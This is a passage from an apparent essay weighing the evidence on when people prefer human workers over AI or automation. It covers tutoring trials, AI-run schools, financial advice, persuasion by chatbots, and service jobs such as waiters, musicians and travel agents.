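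Children have also done well with AI, but with a person checking its work. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the online maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Students who got a question wrong received a pre-written hint, an online chat with a human tutor, or an online chat with an AI. A human tutor checked every AI message before sending it.

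| | Hint | Human tutor | AI with human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correctly answered the first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The AI's lead over human tutors on the next topic could be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

The supervisors approved 76% of the AI's messages with little or no change, and a later review found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. Of the supervisors' edits, 44% were to move faster because a student was losing patience, and 20% were to change the tone. One tutor liked to greet students she had helped before, which the AI couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions. Giving it a memory would let it do this too, though students might still prefer to be remembered by a person.

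In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested an AI that suggested to human tutors what to say. Their trial covered 783 tutors and 1,013 American schoolchildren who had fallen behind in maths. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* reports that 66% of students passed the short test at the end of a lesson when their tutor had the AI, compared with 62% when the tutor worked alone. The gain was 9 percentage points for students of lower-rated tutors. Every student had a human tutor, so the trial can't show whether they needed one.

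Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of generative AI in education that were designed to identify cause and effect. They found that students given AI feedback can do as well as or better than those given a teacher's feedback, but found no evidence yet on whether the gains last.

### Getting children to work

An AI tutor helps only students who use it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) studied 355 children in two American school districts who were supposed to use an AI reading program for at least two half-hour sessions a week. Some worked alone, while others worked in small groups with a person who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading.

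Among the children working alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the program. Counting those children, average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. Having a person there added one minute a week in the first district and four in the second, and children read 71% and 80% more stories. Use was still far below the 30 minutes a week the provider recommends, and reading scores didn't improve.

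The children may not have minded learning from a machine. They didn't use the program in most weeks, which suggests that schools often failed to run the sessions as planned. NSSA's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a Stanford research brief, describes a study of 181,000 students with access to a maths program. Only 5% used it for the recommended 30 minutes a week, and 41% never logged on. Differences between teachers, schools and districts accounted for 57% of the variation in use, so it matters a lot whether adults make time for the program.

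The person who gets children to work doesn't have to be a teacher. In the second district, the helpers were middle school students. Children might not need such helpers if they wanted to use the program.

Looking after children is harder to automate. Software can alert an adult to a fight, but it can't separate the children or comfort the one who got hurt. Parents already pay for this supervision in nurseries and after-school clubs, and childcare workers ranked second, after clergy, in Friis and Riley's survey of jobs that people don't want automated. The work is protected both because people prefer a human to do it and because it is technically difficult to automate, but children need less of it as they grow up.

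### Having a person notice

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 computer science students two tutoring sessions by text. They told the students that one tutor was human and the other was an AI, but the same person taught both sessions. Students found the feedback from both about equally useful. Many doubted that an AI could care about them, and some said they worked harder for the "human" tutor. Others felt more anxious with that tutor about making mistakes or asking too many questions. Students rated their connection with the "human" tutor higher, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance.

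Students may also care who reads their work. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a teacher describes asking students whether an AI could grade everything they wrote, and they all said no. "They want me to see their jokes and emotions," the teacher said. A teacher in the study thought the AI's feedback was better than their own, so good feedback may not be all that students want. But these students also feared that an AI would grade like a checklist, which is a worry about quality.

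Similarly, several teachers in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) did their own marking because they expected students to see AI marking as a shortcut. Students may mind less than these teachers expect. Walker and colleagues cite studies in which high school and college students found AI feedback clearer, more useful and more motivating than feedback from educators.

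People may also do better work when another person will read it. In an experiment in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people wrote captions for either a human or an AI assessor. Among captions of similar length, those written for a human were better. People also said a high score from a human made them happier, apart from its effect on their pay. If schoolwork is similar, a human reader could raise exam results too.

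### What online courses and remote schooling show

Massive open online courses, which became popular in the early 2010s, offered university teaching to anyone with an internet connection. Most people who enrolled never finished. Many of the courses were free to join, so people could sign up out of curiosity, take the part they wanted and leave. Others were busy with jobs and families, or didn't need the certificate. Some may also have dropped out because nobody noticed whether they turned up.

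The courses also had human teachers, usually on video, so low completion suggests at most that learners need somebody to keep them going, not that they need a person to explain things. The AI reading trials are better evidence of that need for encouragement, because the children hadn't signed up out of curiosity and their schools had set time aside. Even in those trials, adding a person didn't get most children close to the recommended amount of reading.

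Remote schooling during the Covid-19 pandemic is a similar case. Many children learned less than usual when schools closed in 2020 and 2021. Most still had human teachers, so their losses don't show whether a machine teaches worse than a person. The losses do fit the idea that children need an adult in the room. During closures, that adult had to be a parent, and many parents also had to work.

During the closures, teachers also had to improvise online lessons, some children had no quiet room or reliable computer, and families were dealing with illness, lost income and isolation. Planned online tutoring has done better. According to NSSA, good studies have found that human tutors also help students online, although the evidence for in-person tutoring is stronger. A teacher's physical presence is therefore useful but not always necessary.

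### Schools with guides instead of teachers

Alpha School, an American network of private schools, separates teaching from the rest of a teacher's job. Software teaches academic subjects for two hours a day, and students spend the rest of the day on activities such as public speaking. Adults called guides motivate and support them. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reports that guides don't plan lessons or grade homework.

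Some wealthy parents pay Alpha up to $75,000 a year in tuition, so they don't insist on a human to explain concepts such as fractions, but they might still reject a school without adults. Alpha promises guides who make every student feel "valued and motivated", so parents may be paying for human attention. They may also be paying for the other students, the activities or a school that few families can afford.

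Alpha says its results put it in the top 1% of American schools, but Krudy and Miller, in *Can AI Teach a Day’s Lessons in Two Hours?*, point out that nobody has independently verified the figures. Arshad describes internal data in which 42% of students met Alpha's goal of learning twice as fast as their peers in both maths and reading. A student could miss that goal and still learn faster than average. But Alpha's students aren't typical. Meyer, in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, notes that applicants attend a trial day and must show that they are "coachable", and that the school pays students for academic success.

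State tests provide more independent evidence. Unbound Academy, a free public school in Arizona, opened in 2025 using Alpha's model but can't select its students the way Alpha does.

| Share of students proficient | Unbound's target | Unbound's result | Arizona average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| English | 65% | 28% | 42% |

These are preliminary results from one year, and the students may have started further behind than the school expected. Jacobs reports that Unbound claims its students learned 2.8 times as fast as the national average on a different test. Both results could be true if the students started far behind. Unbound is a virtual school whose students see staff on a screen, so its results don't show how well software works with adults in the room.

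Texas Preparatory School also used Alpha's software. It was already at risk of closure because of low test scores and failed audits. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the share of students passing state tests rose from 19% to 21%, while the share working at grade level fell from 10% to zero. The state decided to close the school partway through the partnership, which may have hurt the results. Neither school had a comparison group, so the results give reason to doubt Alpha's claims but don't measure the effect of replacing teachers with guides.

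### Fewer teachers or different work?

Tutoring could lose jobs first, because a tutor doesn't usually have to look after a class. In the British trial, 82% of tutors said the AI's most useful feature was that it let them help several students at once. If one tutor could supervise three chats, a company could serve the same students with a third of the tutors. It would need all its tutors only if lower prices tripled its number of students, which is possible because many families and schools can't afford tutoring now. Companies might also hire less experienced tutors, because the AI in the American trial helped the weakest tutors most and cost only about $20 per tutor a year.

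Universities don't need to supervise adults the way schools supervise children, so they could cut teaching staff further. A few physicists could write an AI lesson for thousands of students. Students' comments so far are weak evidence of whether they would object to losing human teachers. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), only 3% of students who suggested improvements asked for continued human support, but they used the AI as an aid within an existing course and still had their teachers.

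Schools for young children have less room to cut staff. Even if software taught every lesson, a class would still need an adult, so the number of adults might change little. Their work would move from explaining to encouraging and supervising. The reading trials used groups of two to five children, which would take more adults than an ordinary class. But guides don't need to know as much about each subject as teachers do, so a school could hire people with less training. It could also give each guide more children.

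Regulators will also influence how many qualified teachers schools employ. By spring 2026, Alpha had applied to open publicly funded charter schools in at least 10 states, and only Arizona had agreed. The Texas Tribune found that officials in all six states it examined had worried about what would happen to teachers' role. Texas rejected Alpha's application but later let most of Alpha's private campuses in the state join a program that helps parents pay tuition. The office running that program didn't consider who or what would teach the children, so parents can use public money to choose guides over teachers.

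## When is a human adviser worth paying for?

Susskind's objection that many clients want a result, not human contact, applies to lawyers too. Someone who wants a valid will might be glad to skip the meeting that lawyers say they need to understand a client's difficulties.

Financial advice is a good test of this objection, because software already chooses many people's investments. If clients cared only about the outcome, they would hardly mind which person they spoke to afterwards.

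### Human advisers and automated portfolios

*Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) studied a large American "hybrid" service between 2014 and 2018. An earlier draft, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), names the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. An algorithm chose each client's investments, while a human adviser explained the plan, kept in touch and helped with matters such as tax and debt. On average, clients were 64 years old and had about $758,000 invested through the service, so they weren't typical savers.

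The researchers compared advisers who kept more of their clients with advisers who kept fewer, because every client had a human adviser and there was no group without one. New clients went to whichever adviser was available, so the two groups of clients were similar. Which adviser a client had made virtually no difference to their portfolio or returns.

Even so, clients cared which adviser they had. After three years, 90.6% of those with a high-retention adviser were still using the service, compared with 86.8% of those with a low-retention adviser. The gap was wider when a client's average return since joining was negative. The chance of leaving in any month was then 0.43% with a high-retention adviser and 0.62% with a low-retention one, compared with 0.33% and 0.44% when the average return was positive.

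High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, and low-retention advisers spent 115. The difference came from meetings the advisers arranged, not ones clients requested. When markets fell, low-retention advisers spent more time with their clients, but by then it was apparently too late to reassure some of them.

Greig and colleagues modelled clients' decisions to stay or leave and estimated that a better adviser was worth a one-off payment of 9.6% of the client's initial wealth. About nine tenths of this value came from clients getting more out of the service, a benefit equal to an extra return of 0.3% a year, or about $2,300 on the average account. Little of the value came from greater confidence in the algorithm.

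This doesn't directly measure the human premium, because nobody paid extra for a better adviser. Some of the benefit may have come from help with tax, which software could also provide. The comparison is also between good advisers and less good ones, so it doesn't show what clients would lose without an adviser.

To explain why clients benefited, the 2023 draft emphasized relief from the discomfort of dealing with an algorithm. The 2025 draft added that clients may enjoy feeling looked after. That enjoyment might last even if the discomfort fades as people get used to algorithms.

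### What clients say and what they pay

Surveys suggest that most clients want a human adviser. Vanguard's *The value of human and robo advice* describes a 2021 survey in which 93% of people with a human adviser said they would still want one if they had to leave their current adviser, including 17% who would choose a hybrid service. Among clients of automated services, 88% said they would be willing to switch to a human.

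Some of these people expected better results from a human adviser. On average, clients thought human advice added 5% a year to their returns and digital advice added 3%. Vanguard also found that clients preferred people for emotional support but software for diversification and tax, which fits Susskind's objection.

Fees give a better idea of how large the premium would need to be. InvestmentNews' *Despite the hype, future of advice is hybrid* gives an older price for Vanguard's automated service of 0.20% of a client's investments a year. The hybrid service that Greig and colleagues studied cost about 0.30%. Clients with more than $1 million pay about 1.04% for advice, much the same as in 2019, according to Open Magazine's *AI Disrupts Wealth Management, But Human Advisors Remain Key*, which covers a McKinsey report.

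On $1 million, those fees come to $2,000, $3,000 and $10,400 a year. A client who expected the same results from all three would choose the hybrid service over the automated one if it was worth only $1,000 more a year to them, but the most expensive option would have to be worth $7,400 more than the hybrid. The most expensive advisers may also do more for their clients.

Steady fees don't prove that clients value the person this much. Firms often deduct a percentage fee from the portfolio, so a client may never notice paying $10,400. A shortage of advisers could also keep fees high. Roberts (2026) reports that 110,000 American advisers are likely to retire by 2034.

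### What changed when chatbots began to give advice

By 2026, people could get financial advice from general-purpose chatbots. In a poll cited by Cohen (2026) in *AI told this client when to retire. Mission Wealth's advisors disagreed*, 18% of American adults had sought financial guidance from AI in the past year. Use is higher among people who invest, although surveys differ widely. In several surveys cited by Baldinger (2026) in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, 54–70% of investors had used AI for investment information or decisions. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reports a figure of only 23%, compared with 40% who used a human adviser or wealth manager. Among British investors over 55, 5% used AI.

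Colliander (2026) reports in *Förmögenhetsförvaltarna pressas av AI*, a Swedish news article, that wealthy investors are asking Claude and ChatGPT about portfolios and tax even though they can afford the best advisers. Many of them use the answers as a second opinion to discuss with their adviser. So far, AI may have taken over some of the adviser's tasks without causing clients to leave.

The quality of AI financial advice depends on what people ask for. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) asked 32 AI models to recommend portfolios for 64 imaginary investors. The advice was generally suitable, and the portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. But the models may have learned in training which investments had done well. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan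 (2026) avoided this problem by collecting AI stock recommendations day by day as markets moved. The models favoured companies in the news, and their portfolios were undiversified and didn't clearly beat comparable stocks.

Human advisers have an advantage over AI in some comparisons, but clients pay for it. In a study of 190 professional advisers and nine AI models reported by King's Business School, most of the models recommended more cautious portfolios than the professionals did. This caution could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, but advisers' fees wiped out much of the difference. For example, a fee that cut annual growth from 5% to 4% would cost someone investing £100,000 about £46,000 over the same period.

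### Do people follow a machine's advice?

Early research, including work by Longoni and colleagues in 2019 on medical diagnosis, found that people were often reluctant to follow algorithms. Yang, Bauer and colleagues found similar reluctance at a German savings bank in autumn 2021 (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025). They asked 130 customers whether to invest €100 in each of ten personal loans, gave them advice and let them decide again. Customers chosen by lottery were paid according to how one of their choices turned out.

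Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker had the final say over the AI's recommendations than when the AI advised alone. The difference was 21 points for riskier loans, but for safer ones it could have been due to chance. The bankers hadn't made the advice more accurate, so customers were responding to the person's involvement. They followed the banker about as often whether or not they knew the banker had used AI.

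These customers had come into a branch, so they may have liked dealing with people more than most customers do. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT came out, and the AI gave recommendations without holding a conversation.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found no such reluctance in an online experiment in April and May 2026. Investors chose between two index funds, one of which would always leave them with more money because of its fees. Some first chatted with an AI or human adviser. Each adviser was randomly assigned one fund to promote, and human advisers earned a commission if the investor chose it. Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund.

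| Who gave the advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 88.6% | 34.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Person without that background | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than ordinary people. Its lead over professionals was small, and it was uncertain partly because only 200 investors talked to a professional. Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Merkle in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

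The fund experiment took place by text and involved only a few pounds, and the human advisers were strangers. A customer sitting in a bank with their savings at stake might still prefer a banker, so the results don't show that people stopped minding AI advice between 2021 and 2026.

The medical evidence is more mixed. People in the medical-advice experiment described earlier rated joint advice no higher than an AI's. The bank's customers, by contrast, followed joint advice more often than an AI's, possibly because they knew the banker had the last word. The medical results are also only ratings, which may not affect what people do, as in Abel and Johnson's story experiment.

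Outside experiments, it can be hard to tell whether patients and legal clients pay a professional because they prefer a person. A patient who trusts a chatbot's diagnosis may still need a doctor to prescribe the drug, and a defendant may hire a lawyer because the court wouldn't let a machine speak for them.

### What makes a person more valuable

The evidence for paying for a human adviser is strongest when the client is anxious. Vanguard's high-retention advisers made the most difference after losses, and the bank's customers relied most on a banker when the loans were risky. A patient facing an operation or a defendant facing trial may well want a human adviser for the same reason, though neither experiment tested this.

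Large stakes can make people anxious, but they also make accuracy more valuable. Someone with a $1 million pension who pays $500 for a second opinion breaks even if it improves the result by 0.05%. A client who pays for this reason wants a better result, whether or not a human provides it.

Unclear goals are another reason to want a conversation. Someone deciding when to retire, for example, may be torn between leisure, security and leaving money to their children. Bisaha (2026), in *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, reports that experts think AI gets the fundamentals right but may struggle with nuanced questions. Greubel and colleagues cite research in which AI advisers made unsuitable recommendations when clients' preferences were ambiguous or conflicting. But chatbots can ask questions too, so better models may fix this weakness.

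Other clients know what they should do but need persuading. The fund experiment suggests that a machine can make the argument at least as well as a person. Baldinger found signs of this outside the laboratory, on an investment platform that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024. Investors who adopted it moved 7.6 percentage points of their investment from individual stocks to index funds, and those with the least diversified portfolios gained most.

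These investors had all chosen to talk to the assistant. Like the children who never opened their reading program, many people who need advice may not ask for it. Vanguard's advisers arranged most of their meetings themselves. An app can send reminders, but people may find it harder to ignore an adviser who is expecting them.

Liability matters most when clients can't check the work. A flaw in a will, for example, might go unnoticed until the client has died. But people may not be careful enough about who is responsible for advice. When Greubel and colleagues told investors that a bank had provided the chatbot and might profit from their choice, the investors followed its advice just as readily.

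### Which advice is relational?

Susskind's objection seems right about tax returns, diversification, routine diagnoses and standard contracts. People used to need a professional to get these things, so the meeting looked like part of what they were buying. McKinsey already expects downward pressure on the price of basic services such as tax projections.

Advice seems more relational when the client has to live through something frightening or make a choice that no calculation can settle. Examples might include holding on to investments during a crash, choosing between treatments near the end of life, or deciding whether to plead guilty. In these cases, a client might pay for a person's support even if a machine would give the same advice. Only the financial example has much evidence, and even there some of the benefit of a human adviser may come from clients' discomfort with algorithms.

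This support may not require many advisers. One who spent 1,000 hours a year in meetings could see about 450 clients for 133 minutes each, as much time as Vanguard's high-retention advisers gave. If those clients' accounts averaged $758,000, a fee of 0.3% would bring in about $1 million a year. But a client with $20,000 would pay only $60, which is unlikely to cover 133 minutes of an adviser's time. This helps explain why a McKinsey partner quoted in InvestmentNews' *AI's uncomfortable question for advisors* (2026) expects human advisers to concentrate on people with more than $1 million to invest and leave more of the other clients to AI.

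## Why have waiters and live musicians survived when other service workers have not?

Waiters and live musicians have kept much of their work partly because many customers come to be looked after or to watch somebody play. Cinema musicians and travel agents lost much of their work because customers wanted a film or a flight and could get it without them. But waiters and musicians have also become less common relative to the population, and no machine yet does everything a waiter does.

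These jobs are a more realistic test of demand for human workers than a survey, because customers have had years to get used to the machines and have spent their own money. The results are harder to interpret, though, because prices, habits and the rest of the economy changed at the same time.

### Pianists and cinema musicians

In 1895, Edwin Votey invented the player piano, which plays itself from a roll of punched paper. Player pianos have almost vanished, while hotels and bars still hire pianists to play background music. The economist Adam Ozimek uses this example in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. He concludes that listeners simply prefer a pianist.

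The player piano was a weak competitor to live musicians, though. Recorded music replaced it, and a bar can now play recordings for almost nothing. A hotel that still pays a pianist must think guests prefer live music, but anyone who looks only at those hotels will miss all the places where recordings replaced musicians.

Ozimek's point about bar bands is stronger. The best recorded live performances cost almost nothing to hear, yet bars all over the United States pay bands that are much worse. The audience gives up quality to be in the room with the players, although some people may come mainly to drink, dance or support a friend in the band.

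By contrast, many cinema musicians lost their work to sound films. According to *The Birth of the Talkies*, American cinemas employed about 20,000 musicians in 1928. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that 9,885 of them lost their jobs in the two years when sound films spread.

The musicians' union appealed to the public, but audiences still went to sound films. TIME's *Weber v Robots* describes a union advertisement in about 600 newspapers that showed a robot plucking a harp beside a howling dog. Local 802 AFM's *Musicians vs the Talkies* recounts that the union's New York branch picketed cinemas and accused them of disregarding "the public's love for live entertainment".

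Audiences may still have liked the orchestras. Sound films also let them hear the actors speak, and few people could choose between live and recorded music for the same film. Today, orchestras sell tickets to screenings of popular films where they play the score live. The musicians do much the same work as in 1927, but people now come for the orchestra.

### Are there more musicians than ever?

Ozimek reports that more than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850. A reader commented on the essay that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times. Both can be right, but the reader's figures imply about 44% fewer musicians per head than in 1900.

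Other official figures don't show a record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 176,200 jobs in 2010, according to Guitar World's *Nearly 1 In 1,000 Americans Is a Working Musician*. An earlier edition of the bureau's *Musicians and Singers* lists 187,600 jobs in 2018, and a later one lists 169,800 in 2024. These counts leave out composers and cover jobs, not people, so they can't disprove Ozimek's claim. But they suggest that the number of performers has recently been flat or falling.

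The 1900 figures are only roughly comparable with later ones. The Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930* gives this warning about many of its occupation figures from before 1910. The bureau's *Report on Occupations* explains that in 1900, if a person had two occupations, its staff recorded only the one that earned more money. A shopkeeper who played at dances on Saturdays was therefore counted only as a shopkeeper. Even so, the 1900 count of musicians would have to be almost twice the true number for musicians per head not to have fallen.

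The remaining musicians can also lose work because audiences shrink. If a church closes, its organist loses a job even if the congregation strongly prefers an organist to a recording. About 35% of musicians' jobs are with religious, civic and similar organizations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects musicians' employment to grow by only 1% between 2024 and 2034, partly because it expects fewer people to go to church activities and classical concerts.

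### Waiters and cashiers

Ozimek argues that the waiter's job has "on paper" been fully automated for over a decade. Tablets that let diners order and pay at the table appeared in 125 branches of the American chain Chili's in 2013 and later spread to thousands of restaurants. Yet the number of jobs has barely changed, from 2.27 million in May 2005 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*) to 2.28 million in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Waiters and Waitresses*). The bureau now expects 2% growth by 2035, whereas Ozimek cites an older forecast of a 1% decline.

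The trend looks worse in counts of people than in counts of jobs. The number of people waiting tables fell from 2.16 million in 2014 to 1.85 million in 2024, according to census survey figures in Data USA's *Waiters & waitresses*. The two sources differ partly because someone who works at two restaurants is one person with two jobs.

More importantly, the tablet automates only ordering and paying. Waiters also carry plates, clear tables, answer questions about the food and check that customers are old enough to drink. They may have survived largely because these tasks are technically hard to automate. Ozimek notes that Olive Garden, another chain, has both tablets and waiters, and takes this as a strong signal that the waiters add value. But the restaurant needs somebody to bring the food anyway, and having that person greet the table adds little to its costs.

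Expensive restaurants are better evidence, because they are less likely to use tablets and some employ extra staff to pull out chairs or clean the table between courses. Diners could pull out their own chairs, so they seem to be paying for the attention. They may also be paying to feel superior to whoever serves them. *Human or Robot?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which customers were less keen on service robots in luxury settings for this reason.

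Cashiers have less of this protection. Ozimek says self-checkout has failed to replace 3.2 million of them, but it may just be replacing them slowly. In *Cashiers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 3.1 million jobs in 2025 and forecasts a 6% fall by 2035, even though it expects retail sales to grow. It attributes the fall to self-checkout and online shopping.

Self-checkout is also a poor test of whether shoppers like cashiers, because it makes shoppers do the scanning. Someone who queues for a cashier may only want somebody else to do that work. Shops still need staff to watch the machines and check the ages of people buying alcohol, so some of the remaining jobs don't depend on what shoppers prefer.

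### Travel agents

Employment at American travel agencies peaked at 191,600 in 1997 and had fallen to 92,600 by 2010, according to the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED table *Employment for Administrative and Support and Waste Management and Remediation Services*. Employment then recovered a little, dropped again during the pandemic and stood at 93,800 in 2025.

Besides competing with online booking, travel agents lost the commission that airlines used to pay them on each ticket. The big American carriers stopped paying the standard commission in 2002, so agents had to charge fees for help that had seemed free. Customers who left then may have liked their agent, but not enough to pay the fee.

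Some reports describe a revival. The Hustle's *Travel agents are back in business* says the number of travel agents on LinkedIn rose by 63% between 2024 and 2025, but official employment at travel agencies fell by 4% over the same period. Official figures may miss self-employed agents. Rosen (2016), in *Government Numbers Miss Strong Growth In Agent Market*, gives an industry estimate of 40,000 of them. Even if all 40,000 were added to the 2025 figure and no self-employed agents were added to the 1997 peak, the 2025 total would still be 30% below the peak.

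The table compares changes in total numbers with changes per head of population, using Census Bureau population estimates.

| | Period | Change in total | Change per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs for musicians and singers | 2010–2024 | −4% | −12% |
| Jobs for waiters | 2005–2025 | 0% | −13% |
| People working as waiters | 2014–2024 | −14% | −20% |
| Jobs at travel agencies | 1997–2025 | −51% | −61% |

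The periods differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but travel agencies clearly lost far more of their jobs. The first three rows show that an occupation can survive without growing. Americans became much richer over these years but employed fewer waiters and musicians per head.

### Chess professionals

Chess is a clearer test than any of these because the machine is both better and cheaper. A free program on a phone can beat the world champion. Programs play each other in online tournaments at a level no human can reach, but far more people follow the human championship, where the players in the 2024 title match shared a prize fund of $2.5 million.

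Chess tournaments ban secretly relaying a computer's moves as cheating, even though it produces better chess. This fits Susskind's point that people enjoy watching others test human limits.

Official statistics don't count chess professionals separately, so it is hard to say whether more people make a living from chess now than in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Many top players also earn money from teaching and streaming.

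### Starbucks and Klarna change course

Some companies have recently gone back to relying on people after automating. Imas opens the essay on scarcity with Starbucks, which spent years automating its coffee shops and trying to run them with fewer workers. The company decided this was a mistake and put more baristas in each shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay.

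Results since then have been good. Sales at comparable shops rose 7.2% worldwide in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Starbucks Q4 revenue falls 4.5 pct, net income surges 408.8 pct* (2026). Total revenue fell, mainly because Starbucks had moved its Chinese shops into a joint venture. The operating margin rose from 2.9% to 10.8%, partly because the company spent less on restructuring.

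It is much less clear that the baristas were responsible. The average customer's bill rose by 5.2%, while the number of transactions rose by only 1.8%. Friendlier shops might persuade people to buy a second coffee, but higher prices or fancier drinks would also raise the average bill. Durbin (2026) reports in *Starbucks says US sales remain a bright spot as quarterly revenue falls* that autumn drinks drew customers and matcha brought in more of them in the afternoon.

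Starbucks had also closed 627 shops in North America and Europe in September 2025. If those were its weakest shops, excluding them could have raised the average growth rate. Some of their customers probably moved to another Starbucks nearby.

Even if the change of strategy raised sales, the extra staff may not be the reason, because Starbucks introduced ceramic cups and better seats at the same time, and neither needs a barista. More staff can also shorten the queue, which would please customers who don't care whether a person or a machine makes their coffee. Starbucks could find out more by adding baristas to a random selection of shops and comparing their sales with the rest. Starbucks is also only one company, and companies whose automation went well have less reason to announce a change of strategy.

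Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the other popular example. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

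The reversal was smaller than it sounds. Klarna kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Siemiatkowski's complaint was also about quality. A customer with a disputed payment may ask for a person because the chatbot can't resolve it, and a better chatbot would remove that reason. Siemiatkowski has since described human service as something for VIPs, which would be closer to a human premium, but he is predicting what customers will want.

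### When people choose the machine

People often pick the machine when they have a real choice. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned some applicants to a human interviewer and some to a voice AI, and let others choose between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

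Of the applicants who chose an interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Convenience is a likely reason, because the AI could interview them whenever they wanted, including straight away. The share was 82% among remote applicants and 69% among those who had walked into an office.

Applicants may also have picked the interviewer they thought would make them look better. Those who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the language test, averaging 3.14 out of 6 compared with 3.37 for those who chose a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up study that treats the choice as strategic. Among applicants who had no choice, those interviewed by the AI did get offers more often, at 9.7% compared with 8.7% for those interviewed by a person.

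About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to a machine. In another experiment, *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of invited applicants completed an AI interview. But that interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and the experiment had no human interview to compare it with, so applicants may have been put off by the interview itself more than by the AI.

Parcel delivery shows a similar pattern. Li and colleagues studied parcel stations at 32 Chinese universities in 2024, where students and staff could pay for delivery by a robot or a human courier. They collected about 97% of all parcels themselves. Robots carried 57% of the 241,517 parcels that were delivered, but fees and delivery times may have differed, so this doesn't mean that 57% of customers preferred robots at the same price.

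Customers were more likely to choose a robot to deliver items such as condoms and lingerie. The human premium was probably negative for these items, because a robot can't recognize the customer or gossip. Customers were slightly more likely to choose a person in bad weather, but that may simply be because they trusted a courier to cope better with rain and snow.

Taxi passengers have even paid more for rides without a driver. In spring 2025, Obi, an app that compares fares, found that San Francisco rides averaged about $20 with Waymo, $16 with Uber and $14 with Lyft. Some Waymo passengers may have paid for the novelty, the car or a smoother ride, and some may have saved on a tip. But many evidently didn't value a driver's company enough to choose it even when it was cheaper.

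### What did the customer come for?

Cinema musicians and bar bands had similar skills and faced competition from the same recordings, but people came to hear the band, whereas the cinema orchestra accompanied a film. In general, workers keep their jobs when customers are paying for the encounter itself, and lose them when the encounter is only a means to something else, as in a job interview, a delivery, a taxi ride or a call about a refund.

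A fairer way to apply this rule is to ask in advance whether customers would pay to end the encounter sooner. With hindsight, anyone can claim that a job survived because customers valued the encounter. Shoppers at a checkout would be glad to finish in half the time, as would most people on hold to their bank, but concertgoers would feel cheated if the band played for half as long.

By this test, waiters do two different jobs. Office workers with 40 minutes for lunch want to order, eat and pay, so ordering on a tablet suits them. A couple celebrating an anniversary don't want to be hurried, and may enjoy talking to the waiter about the wine. If machines can one day carry plates safely, restaurants that serve quick lunches will probably lose their waiters long before those that serve anniversary dinners.

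The rule does little to predict how fast jobs will disappear. Three million Americans still work as cashiers, although few shoppers go to a supermarket for contact with a cashier. The remaining travel agents may also be less secure than they look. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* gives 61,500 jobs in 2025 and predicts almost no change by 2035, because people still want advice on unusual trips and help when something goes wrong. But customers value that advice and help mostly for the results, and the bureau already lists AI tools among the things that may limit demand for agents.

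## Does automation elsewhere move spending toward human work?

When automation makes a product cheaper, buyers can spend the money they save on other things, which can create work for people in other industries. Imas gives the example of American farming, which employed about 40% of workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap and people could only eat so much, so money and workers moved to manufacturing and then to services.

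AI could move spending toward human work in the same way. Past growth increased spending on services and on products that take a lot of labour, but nobody has measured how much of that money went to work that buyers wanted a person to do. The shift also depends on buyers' incomes, because people who lose their wages to AI may spend less on human services however cheap everything else becomes.

### Prices and incomes

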